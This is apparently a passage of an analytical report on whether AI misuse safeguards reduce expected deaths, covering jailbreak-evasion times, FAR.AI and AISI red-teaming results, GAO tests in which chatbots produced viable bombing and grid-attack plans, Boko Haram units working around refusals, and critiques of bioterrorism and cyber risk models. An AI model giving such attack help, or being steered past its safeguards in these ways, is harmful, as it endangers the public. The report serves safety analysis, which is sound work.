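For guns, vehicles, fire and simple bombs, the premise that the deadliest attacks come from the most capable attackers is weak over most of the range of severity. If deaths follow a power law with α = 2.4 from ten deaths upwards, attacks that kill fewer than 200 people account for about 70% of expected deaths in that range. Attackers acting alone or in pairs have killed nearly that many people in a single attack. If α is 2.2, the share falls to 45%, and the rest comes from larger attacks, for which organisation seems to matter more.

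The premise is more plausible for large coordinated attacks and for chemical or biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, because few people have the skills or resources these require. But Aum's record is a reason not to assume that capable attackers will kill as many people as they intend.

For harm that spreads by itself, the premise depends on which kind of attacker starts more outbreaks. That depends on how many attackers of each kind there are and how likely each is to start one. Suppose that, in the example of safeguards A and B, one successful novice attack in 1,000 starts an epidemic that kills a million people. Safeguard A, which mainly stops novices, then cuts expected deaths by 66%, while B, which mainly stops capable attackers, cuts them by 37%. If one capable attack in 100 also starts such an epidemic, the cuts are 52% and 51%. Capable attackers are then ten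 times as likely to cause an epidemic, but novices make 19 times as many attacks, so the two safeguards prevent about the same number of deaths.

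## Which attackers AI safeguards stop, and what blocked attackers do next

An AI company rarely knows whether its model has refused a teenager or a trained cell. Getting past a safeguard takes time and skill, and the cell has more of both, so refusals should stop novices more often than capable attackers. If the difference is large, the safeguard will resemble safeguard A, which cut attacks by 91% but expected deaths by only 12%.

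### How the cost of evasion sorts attackers

Suppose that a person trying to evade a safeguard has the same chance of success in every hour of trying. If success takes τ hours on average and the person gives up after T hours, then

chance that the safeguard stops them = e^(−T/τ)

Skill lowers τ. Money, patience and colleagues raise T.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured τ for experts. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. AISI expects a novice would need "far longer" but gives no figure.

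In this illustration, novices take ten times as long as experts, and everyone gives up after 20 hours. The last two columns of the table use the attackers from the example of safeguards A and B, in which 95% are novices who kill ten people each and 5% are capable attackers who kill 10,000 each. Capable attackers here are as skilled at evasion as the experts, and nobody who fails tries anything else.

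| Average time, expert | Average time, novice | Experts stopped | Novices stopped | Cut in attacks | Cut in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 hours | 70 hours | 6% | 75% | 72% | 7% |
| 70 hours | 700 hours | 75% | 97% | 96% | 76% |
| 700 hours | 7,000 hours | 97% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97% |

The safeguard is most selective at middling strength, when it is too hard for most novices but still easy for experts. Counting attacks understates the improvement from raising the time an expert needs from seven hours to 70, which increases the cut in attacks from 72% to 96% and the cut in expected deaths from 7% to 76%. If capable attackers are willing to spend 200 hours instead of 20, the safeguard has to be ten times stronger again to stop the same share of them.

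*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) provides some direct evidence that skill matters this much. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. On Grok 4.5, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks and expert guidance found another 385, about 12 times as many per attack tried. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the counts were 18 and 231, a ratio of about 26. Neither approach found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used only publicly documented methods, so the results show that those two models withstand a basic attack, but not how they would fare against a determined specialist.

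Specialists have usually been able to get past AI safeguards. By the time of its report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later needed six hours to develop one that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. These results come from AISI's own experts, who resemble well-trained attackers with experience of many models and no fear of arrest. The six hours also covers only the time needed to get answers from the model, which is a small part of the time an attack takes.

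The tenfold gap between novices and experts is a guess, and it could shrink. Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people can use it without the skill needed to find it. The ten-minute result in AISI's report came from a vulnerability that was already public. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and software like that would give novices much of an expert's speed if it became widely available. Some safeguards may also take little skill to evade. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that researchers at Cisco got past major chatbots' biological safeguards within five conversational turns.

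### What makes capable attackers easier to stop

Capable attackers may need AI less. A team with its own chemists gains little from a chatbot's advice on chemistry, so it has little reason to spend 20 hours trying to get that advice. A developer might therefore block such a team more often than the table suggests, but the block would not prevent the attack because the team would carry on without the model.

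Novices have more to gain from AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as non-experts with only the internet. For novices who attempt the task, blocking access to AI removes help that they could not easily replace.

Detection, by contrast, can threaten a capable group more than a novice. A lone novice whose account is flagged loses a subscription and may get a visit from the police, while an organisation could lose a secret weapons programme it has spent years on. The organisation may also need more help from the model. If each session has an independent 1% chance of alerting the developer, the chance of at least one alert is 5% over five sessions and 87% over 200. Projects that need months of advice are therefore easier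 to notice than a single question about a simple weapon.

OpenAI uses this kind of reasoning in its GPT-5.6 system card. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. So the chance of a refusal depends on the user's history as well as the request, which should hinder long, suspicious projects.

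All of this requires the developer to connect the sessions. A group that splits its questions between several accounts, or asks only those that look harmless, gives a much weaker signal than one person who asks everything from one account. Such measures may also be unable to stop some attackers. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme because they can't block it.

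Safeguards are also stronger for some subjects than for others, which may make them better at preventing the worst attacks. AISI found that the same model could take much more expert time to jailbreak for biological requests than for others, because companies have concentrated their defences there. Suppose that 99 attackers plan bombings that would each kill ten people and one plans a biological attack that would kill 10,000. A safeguard that stops 30% of bombers and 80% of biological attackers cuts expected attacks by 30.5% and expected deaths by about 75%. Even if a safeguard stops mostly novices within each type of attack, it can still stop a larger share of the deadliest type.

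### Tests by government investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. Safeguards activated in all four chatbots, but they still provided usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

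GAO called the resulting plans largely viable. It had outside experts check them, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date when the expected event was not taking place.

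GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in a video interview produced by the agency that the company counted a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as steering the user towards something less harmful. On those figures, the model refused or redirected two-thirds of the requests, but the investigators still got what they wanted. IBTimes UK says that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended.

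The investigators posed as ordinary users, but they were professional researchers who combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. They resemble a patient, educated attacker with ordinary accounts, somewhere between a novice and a trained cell. GAO said the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Four trials are too few to compare the companies, and they don't show what share of novices would have given up after the first refusals.

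Anthropic objected that GAO did not measure uplift because it had no baseline without AI. This is correct. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter to someone whose motivation fades. But Walsh pointed out that a chatbot cannot go to the shop, so the saving matters less to an attacker who spends most of the time buying materials and avoiding arrest.

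The scenarios also limit what the test can show about severity. Bombings kill from zero to several hundred people, and the grid attack was meant to cause economic damage. Since AISI found biological safeguards harder to defeat than others, the 12-hour figure should not be applied to biological weapons. The models have also changed. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra and found that it generally refused more of them, though nobody outside the company has verified this.

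### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The best evidence on organised groups comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what the interviewees told her. Both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which managed paid accounts on several platforms and turned the models' answers into advice for commanders. Operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders in person, with about 30 to 50 people at one session. The interviewees described refusals as manageable. When a model refused a request, trained users worked around it, asked the outside trainers for help or moved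 to another account.

Most fighters could not use the tools themselves and passed their questions up to the units. Boko Haram therefore needed only a few people who could evade a safeguard for everyone else, so the relevant τ for an organisation in the formula above is that of its most skilled members. Outside help also makes the distinction between novices and capable attackers less clear, because a local cell with little technical knowledge can get past a safeguard as an expert would if it can consult one.

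The interviews rely on the memories of former members, who were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, although HSToday describes training that continued into 2025. The safeguards they encountered were therefore older than those on current models, and the study does not assess whether the same approach would work today. It includes only people who could be reached in north-east Nigeria and agreed to talk. It does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

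Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. If they are right, AI raised the severity of attacks that Boko Haram would have carried out anyway. A safeguard that worked would have made those attacks less deadly but no less frequent, so a count of attacks would not have shown its benefit.

The uses were conventional. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that such cases have not yet reached the threshold of catastrophic mass-casualty attacks, but that small gains can add up to new capabilities. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". HSToday reports that some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons. The interviews are good evidence that an organised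 group could evade the safeguards of 2023 to 2025, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a group could use a model to kill many thousands of people.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Developers set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and some of these depend on the type of attacker as well as the type of weapon. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its "High"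 level covers helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

The two thresholds affect expected casualties differently. Help with known weapons mainly enables more people to carry out kinds of attack that are already possible. Help with novel weapons could also raise the largest possible death toll. If the tail is heavy enough, that raises mean severity even if the number of attacks stays the same. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from past attacks.

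The CB-1 threshold covers large attacks as well as small ones. Smallpox, for example, is a known pathogen and killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since an epidemic's death toll depends little on who started it, safeguards that stop only novices might still prevent some of the worst outcomes.

Such safeguards would do much less against the teams that CB-2 describes. An expert-backed team has a low τ and a high T, so a safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat would add little to its work. A developer whose safety case covers only novices has not addressed these attackers. The thresholds are yes-or-no judgements about what a model can do. They don't measure how often anyone would use the capability, how likely an attempt would be to succeed or how many people it would kill.

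### How attackers responded to earlier security measures

Even a safeguard that works may move attacks elsewhere instead of preventing them. Criminologists call this displacement, and researchers have studied it for decades at airports and embassies.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its method, vector autoregression with interventions, is roughly a set of equations that predict the number of attacks of each type in a quarter from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. Each equation also has a term that switches on when a policy begins, such as the introduction of metal detectors at American airports in 1973. Enders and Sandler could then estimate whether a fall in one type of attack went with a rise in another.

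After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and threats fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The United States stepped up the fortification of its embassies in 1976, and in the long run there were fewer incidents in which attackers seized a building and held hostages, but more assassinations. Both measures reduced the type of attack they targeted, but they also seem to have led some attackers to switch to other types.

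The design cannot rule out other causes. For instance, the United States and Cuba also signed an agreement on hijackers in February 1973, so metal detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings. The counts also don't measure deaths. Replacing one building seizure with one assassination could increase deaths, because an assassination is meant to kill, whereas many hostages survive. But a building seizure can also kill dozens of people, which an assassination rarely does.

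Extra security could make attacks on protected targets deadlier, either because attackers use more force to overcome it or because it discourages the less capable attackers and leaves only the more dangerous. *Does Target-hardening Result in Deadlier Terrorist Attacks against Protected Targets?* (Hsu and McDowall, 2017) used time series to compare how deadly attacks on protected targets were before and after security was added. It found no evidence that protection made the attacks deadlier.

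This result counts against a strong version of the argument about safeguards. If security mostly filters out novices, and novices kill far fewer people, the attacks that remain should kill more people on average. They apparently didn't. The filter may have been weak, or capability may have had little to do with deaths per attack, as Clauset and Gleditsch's comparison of terrorist groups also suggests. But fatal attacks on any one kind of protected target are rare, so a study like this could easily miss a change in the chance of a very large attack. The study also doesn't cover attacks that moved to unprotected targets.

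Unlike a metal detector, which protects a place, an AI safeguard withholds a tool and leaves the attacker's target as exposed as before. Displacement therefore means that a blocked attacker finds the same help elsewhere or plans an attack that does not need it.

### What a refused user does next

When a model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may give up, get the help from another model or choose a simpler attack. Suppose 100 attackers are each planning an ambitious attack with AI. Each has a 10% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. With a slightly less useful open-weight model, the chance of success is 8%. A simpler attack works 60% of the time and kills five people. The table shows the expected results.

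| What the 100 attackers do | Successful attacks | Deaths | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody blocks them | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| All give up | 0 | 0 | – |
| All use an open-weight model | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| All choose a simpler attack | 60 | 300 | 5 |
| 50 give up, 20 use an open-weight model, 30 choose a simpler attack | 19.6 | 1,690 | 86 |

The blocking rate would be 100% in every row except the first. When blocked attackers move to an open-weight model, attacks and deaths both fall by 20%, so severity stays the same. When they move to a simpler attack, there are six times as many successful attacks, but deaths fall by 97%. In the mixed case, successful attacks almost double while deaths fall by 83%. The 20 people who found another model cause 95% of the remaining deaths.

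Displacement to simpler attacks can also increase expected deaths if the ambitious attack would probably have failed, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did. An ambitious attack with a 0.2% chance of killing 1,000 people causes two expected deaths, compared with three for the simpler attack. In this example, blocking an attacker who then switches reduces expected deaths only if the ambitious attack has more than a 0.3% chance of success. If the ambitious attack could kill a million people, the break-even chance is three in a million.

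Refused users' chances of getting help from another model depend partly on how well the other models are guarded. FAR.AI estimated that finding a working universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two models on which its search failed. Someone who only wants an answer can use the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, so a strong safeguard at one company protects mainly against people who don't look elsewhere or who need something that only the best-guarded models can do.

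Open-weight models are even harder to guard. AISI says that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off its monitoring, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that safeguards on closed models are quite strong when a developer uses all of them well. He expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident to involve either a poorly guarded closed model or an open-weight one. He and his co-authors define such an incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

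Running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some technical knowledge, which should favour capable attackers. But people also share versions with the safeguards already removed, so a novice who finds one doesn't need the skill to modify it. Casper says about 15,000 such models are available on Hugging Face. Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. People who can retrain a biological model are mostly experts, so this safeguard, too, would work better against novices.

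The quality of open-weight models also limits substitution. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If open-weight models lag by a similar amount in other fields, safeguards on the best closed models delay attackers who are willing to switch. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare.

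A safeguard prevents more deaths over time if blocked attackers give up than if they switch to an open-weight model. Suppose a new capability would let capable attackers kill 500 people a year in expectation, and an open-weight model with the same capability appears after six months. A perfect safeguard would prevent 500 expected deaths every year if the attackers give up, but only 250 in total if they switch. The benefit of delay lasts longer if models keep gaining abilities that make attacks deadlier, because attackers who depend on open-weight models then stay several months behind.

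## How severity enters current models of AI misuse risk

To convert safeguard test results into expected deaths, an analyst has to decide how many people a successful attack kills and whether that number depends on the attacker. Two current models use the same severity figure for every attacker, so their expected deaths must fall in proportion to the number of successful attacks. A set of cyberattack models uses different damage figures for different kinds of attacker. In another approach, forecasters estimated only the chance that an epidemic would exceed a given death toll.

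### One damage figure for every novice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could build one around a number for expected harm, which a blocking rate cannot provide. Their method has four steps:

1. Experts write requests that someone planning a particular kind of attack would make. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how long they need.
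2. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, both with no AI and with an unguarded model.
3. The developer adds the time spent on evading safeguards, which gives a slower success curve for the guarded model.
4. Experts estimate how many attempts novices would make, how long they would keep going and how much damage a success would cause.

The risk in each situation is then

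risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time people invest. The integral is the average chance of success. The model's uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model.

The third step uses the equation

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

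where Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day and E(r) is the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If 60 days of work come with 30 days of jailbreaking, a novice with the guarded model has the same chance of success on day 90 as a novice with an unguarded model has on day 60.

The equation for risk without AI seems to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for the unguarded model, although the paper defines a separate curve for novices with no AI. As printed, the subtraction would compare a guarded model with an unguarded one, and the guarded model could never appear to add any risk.

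Severity enters only through D, which has the same value for every attempt. Dividing the risk with safeguards by the risk without them cancels both a and D:

share of harm remaining = average chance of success with safeguards / average chance without them

Suppose success takes six months with an unguarded model, jailbreaking adds three months, and the number of people willing to continue halves with every doubling of the time required. Two-thirds as many people then succeed, so the safeguards prevent a third of successful attacks and a third of expected deaths, whether D is ten or ten million. The two fractions are equal because the covariance term that would separate them is zero by construction.

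A single value of D can still be the correct mean of a heavy-tailed distribution, but that mean may differ between attackers who get past the safeguards and those who give up. In the same example, suppose that people willing to work for nine months or more would kill three times as many people per attack as those who stop earlier. The safeguards would still prevent a third of successful attacks but only 14% of expected deaths. This pattern is plausible if longer planning makes attacks deadlier, as it does in the 2007 toy model of terrorism by Clauset and colleagues.

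The value of D also determines whether the developer may release the model, because the safety case compares total expected harm with a fixed threshold. If the estimate of D is too low by a factor of three, so is the estimate of risk, even if the red-teaming results are accurate.

Clymer and colleagues cover only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case includes the claim that the AI could push risk above the threshold only by helping novices with one kind of attack. Expert judgement of the model's capabilities has to support that claim. If it is false, both the rate and the severity leave out attacks by capable teams. The red-teamers are supposed to be more skilled than the average novice, which makes the estimate cautious for novices but not for specialists.

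They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. An AI model that helped someone carry out a deadlier attack in the same time would therefore add nothing to the estimate. They call their work a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Their equations could easily take a separate a, D and success curve for each type of attacker, but these would be hard to estimate.

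### One death toll for every epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does separate attackers by skill. The report, from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, considers individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It multiplies six quantities:

expected annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

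A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15–13%). These estimates do not account for any new safeguards or other countermeasures.

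The first four quantities vary by group, but E and D do not. Whoever is behind a release, it has a 20% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it kills 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The central estimate of expected deaths therefore rises sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, the same factor as the probability.

Assuming the same death toll for every attacker is easier to defend here than in most models, because the size of an epidemic depends little on who started it. Assuming the same value of E for every attacker is more doubtful. Righetti notes that an attacker must pick a strain that will spread between people, which even experts would find difficult. Expertise might well improve the odds of picking one.

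The cut-off at 10,000 deaths also removes the lower end of the severity distribution. A release that killed 9,000 people would count as a failure and add nothing to expected deaths. This hardly affects the total if successful epidemics kill millions, but the model cannot describe smaller biological attacks.

AI could also help attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti's central estimate with that capability is 50,000 deaths a year. His parameter table links this capability to E, the chance that a release takes off, although a more dangerous virus could also raise D.

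### Medians and means

The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of Righetti's simulated estimates, which are so skewed that their means are much higher. The 90% range for expected deaths per year is 146 to 35,000 without AI uplift and about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If both distributions are roughly log-normal, their means are about 8,000 and 58,000, or about four times the medians.

Someone who is uncertain about the risk and wants to know expected annual casualties should use the mean, because the pessimistic possibilities contribute most of it. The choice of estimate barely affects the sevenfold increase, but it could change a decision that compares expected deaths with a fixed limit or with the cost of a safeguard.

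Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The upper end of their range for deaths with AI was 250,000. They broadly agreed with Righetti's central estimates but were extremely uncertain.

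### How uplift changes who causes the expected deaths

Righetti's summary table allows us to calculate how much of the risk comes from each group. Where a row below has two figures, the one after the arrow is with AI help.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
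| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of epidemics without AI help | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of epidemics with AI help | 18% | 63% | 19% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the rows above them for each group. For PhDs without AI help, 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million gives 0.006 releases a year, out of a total of about 0.0087. The rounded inputs imply a yearly epidemic risk of 0.17% without AI help and 1.4% with it, reasonably close to the simulated 0.15% and 1.05%.

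The percentages in the row on practical obstacles must be success rates, although Righetti's summary table labels them as the share who would be "caught or stopped". A more detailed table gives 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates, and Righetti explains that PhDs do better partly because they have more convincing reasons to order materials. If the percentages were failure rates, the PhDs' share without AI help would be 36% instead of 70%.

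Without AI help, PhDs cause most of the risk because they are far more likely to succeed and, in Righetti's judgement, ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. With AI help, the other groups together account for more of the risk because they are much larger. Even if AI didn't change how many people try, the PhDs' share of the risk would fall to 30%.

Safeguards that work mainly on novices look much better in this model than safeguard A did in the earlier example. If they denied AI help to everyone except the PhDs, they would prevent 90% of the epidemics that AI would otherwise add. Safeguards that denied help only to the PhDs would prevent the other 10%. Uplift can therefore shift expected harm towards the people whom safeguards stop most easily.

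Righetti also estimates that about half of would-be attackers continue each time the time required doubles. The median answers in a survey he uses imply that, among science and engineering graduates without AI, 63% of successes would come from people willing to work for at least a year. To add many more successes, AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months. A jailbreak that takes weeks would probably discourage many of them.

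This conclusion depends on how many people would try, and there is very little evidence about that. Righetti's range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million each year. With the other inputs unchanged, PhDs' share of epidemics would be between 19% and 96% without AI help, and between 2% and 68% with it. AI help lowers the share in every case, but at the top of the range PhDs still cause most of the risk.

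It also depends on releases by all three groups being equally severe on average. With AI help, the other two groups together cause 4.7 times as many epidemics as the PhDs. If a release by a PhD killed 4.7 times as many people on average as a release by the others, because it was more likely to take off or because the virus was deadlier, PhDs would cause half of expected deaths.

Counting attempts would be misleading even if every epidemic killed the same number of people. If Righetti's yearly rates also apply to people who could not succeed, about 2.6 people a year would try without AI help. PhDs would make fewer than 2% of those attempts but cause 70% of the epidemics, so a developer that blocked 98% of would-be attackers might still miss most of the risk. With AI help, the gap would be smaller but still large, with PhDs making about 1% of attempts and causing 18% of epidemics.

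The model excludes states and larger groups. It would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, for example, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The shift towards novices therefore applies only to people acting alone or nearly alone, and Righetti treats the total as more like a lower bound for biological risk from AI.

### Separate damage estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further in letting harm differ between attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack with the formula

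expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Criminal groups of intermediate skill attack small and large companies with ransomware, and more skilled attackers sabotage small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the four factors without AI, with late-2025 AI, and with a future AI that can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

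Damage can therefore vary with the attacker, and AI can change how much damage occurs. But the scenarios do not isolate the effect of the attacker's skill on damage, because any two with different attackers also differ in target or method. The paired ransomware and infrastructure scenarios hold the attacker constant and vary the size of the target.

Those pairs help test whether AI makes attacks more severe by enabling attacks on larger targets. The results show no general shift towards larger targets. For ransomware, AI increased the estimated number of attackers who target small companies but changed the number who target large ones little. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew more than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites rose less.

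AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine cyber scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs, but the researchers found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the overall increase. In Righetti's model, by contrast, help for less qualified people accounts for most of the added risk. The cyber estimates are too uncertain to show that the two fields really differ.

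To see whether AI mattered more through the number of attacks or their severity, they divided the increase between the four factors. Because the factors multiply, they measured each one's contribution by the logarithm of its increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and raised damage per attack by 50%, the number of attackers would account for 63% of the increase and damage for 37%. No factor dominated in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the largest. A measure that counted only attacks would therefore miss part of AI's effect in some scenarios.

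### How an estimate can lose its tail

In the two scenarios where current AI appeared to reduce risk, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, part of the fall comes from the treatment of rare, costly attacks. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that damage per attack is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $50 million. The mean is then $9.8 million. Lowering only the maximum, to $10 million, reduces the mean to $3.2 million.

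Something similar happened in the cyber models, where language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates of AI's effect. These estimates often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. Murray and colleagues give this as one reason expected damage fell. The other was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder some attackers.

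Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of quantities such as damage and the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of total risk also had heavier tails, especially for more capable AI. The other eight scenarios thus rely on simulated experts, who gave less weight to extreme outcomes in the only direct comparison.

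Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that experts find it hard to account for extreme events when they estimate an average, and that modelling the tail separately would probably improve accuracy. Their distribution also has a fixed maximum, so the simulation cannot produce an attack with damage above the highest fitted value.

Their ranges describe uncertainty about *average* yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. An expert could be certain that losses average $1 billion a year and still expect $100 million in most years and $10 billion in a few. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes both kinds of statement as goals. One of its examples gives the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount, and another gives confidence that expected annual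 damage exceeds $1 billion. The published cyber results support only the second kind.

All damage is in US dollars, and the models contain no estimate of deaths, even for attacks on infrastructure.

The risk models also leave out safeguards. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's capabilities, and suggest adding a factor for the probability of getting that access. A single factor would reduce attacks and damage by the same proportion, so representing safeguards that stop some types of attacker more than others would require a separate factor for each type.

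### Forecasts of one death toll

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

The experts also forecast the risk with both safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Their median forecast fell to 0.4%, which would remove more than 90% of the risk added by AI. The combined figure does not show how much of that reduction would come from the AI safeguards. It is also a forecast, and nobody has observed how these measures affect epidemics.

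These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's. His model covers only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups, and it counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people.

Severity enters the forecast only as a threshold. An epidemic that kills 101,000 people counts the same as one that kills 50 million, and one that kills 90,000 does not count at all. Calculating expected deaths from epidemics above the threshold also requires their average death toll, which depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. If death tolls above the threshold follow a power law with α = 2.4, the average is 350,000, and a 1.5% yearly chance of such an epidemic means about 5,000 expected deaths a year. If α is 2.1, the average is 1.1 million, and the same chance means about 16,500.

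Because the forecast uses a threshold, it also doesn't show which epidemics the safeguards would prevent. A fall from 1.5% to 0.4% means 73% fewer such epidemics, but it is consistent with very different reductions in deaths. Suppose these epidemics would kill a million people on average without safeguards, or 15,000 a year in expectation. Expected deaths would fall by about 7% if the safeguards stopped only epidemics that barely pass 100,000 deaths, and by about 97% if only epidemics of that size remained.

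## Measures of harm that register rare, very large attacks

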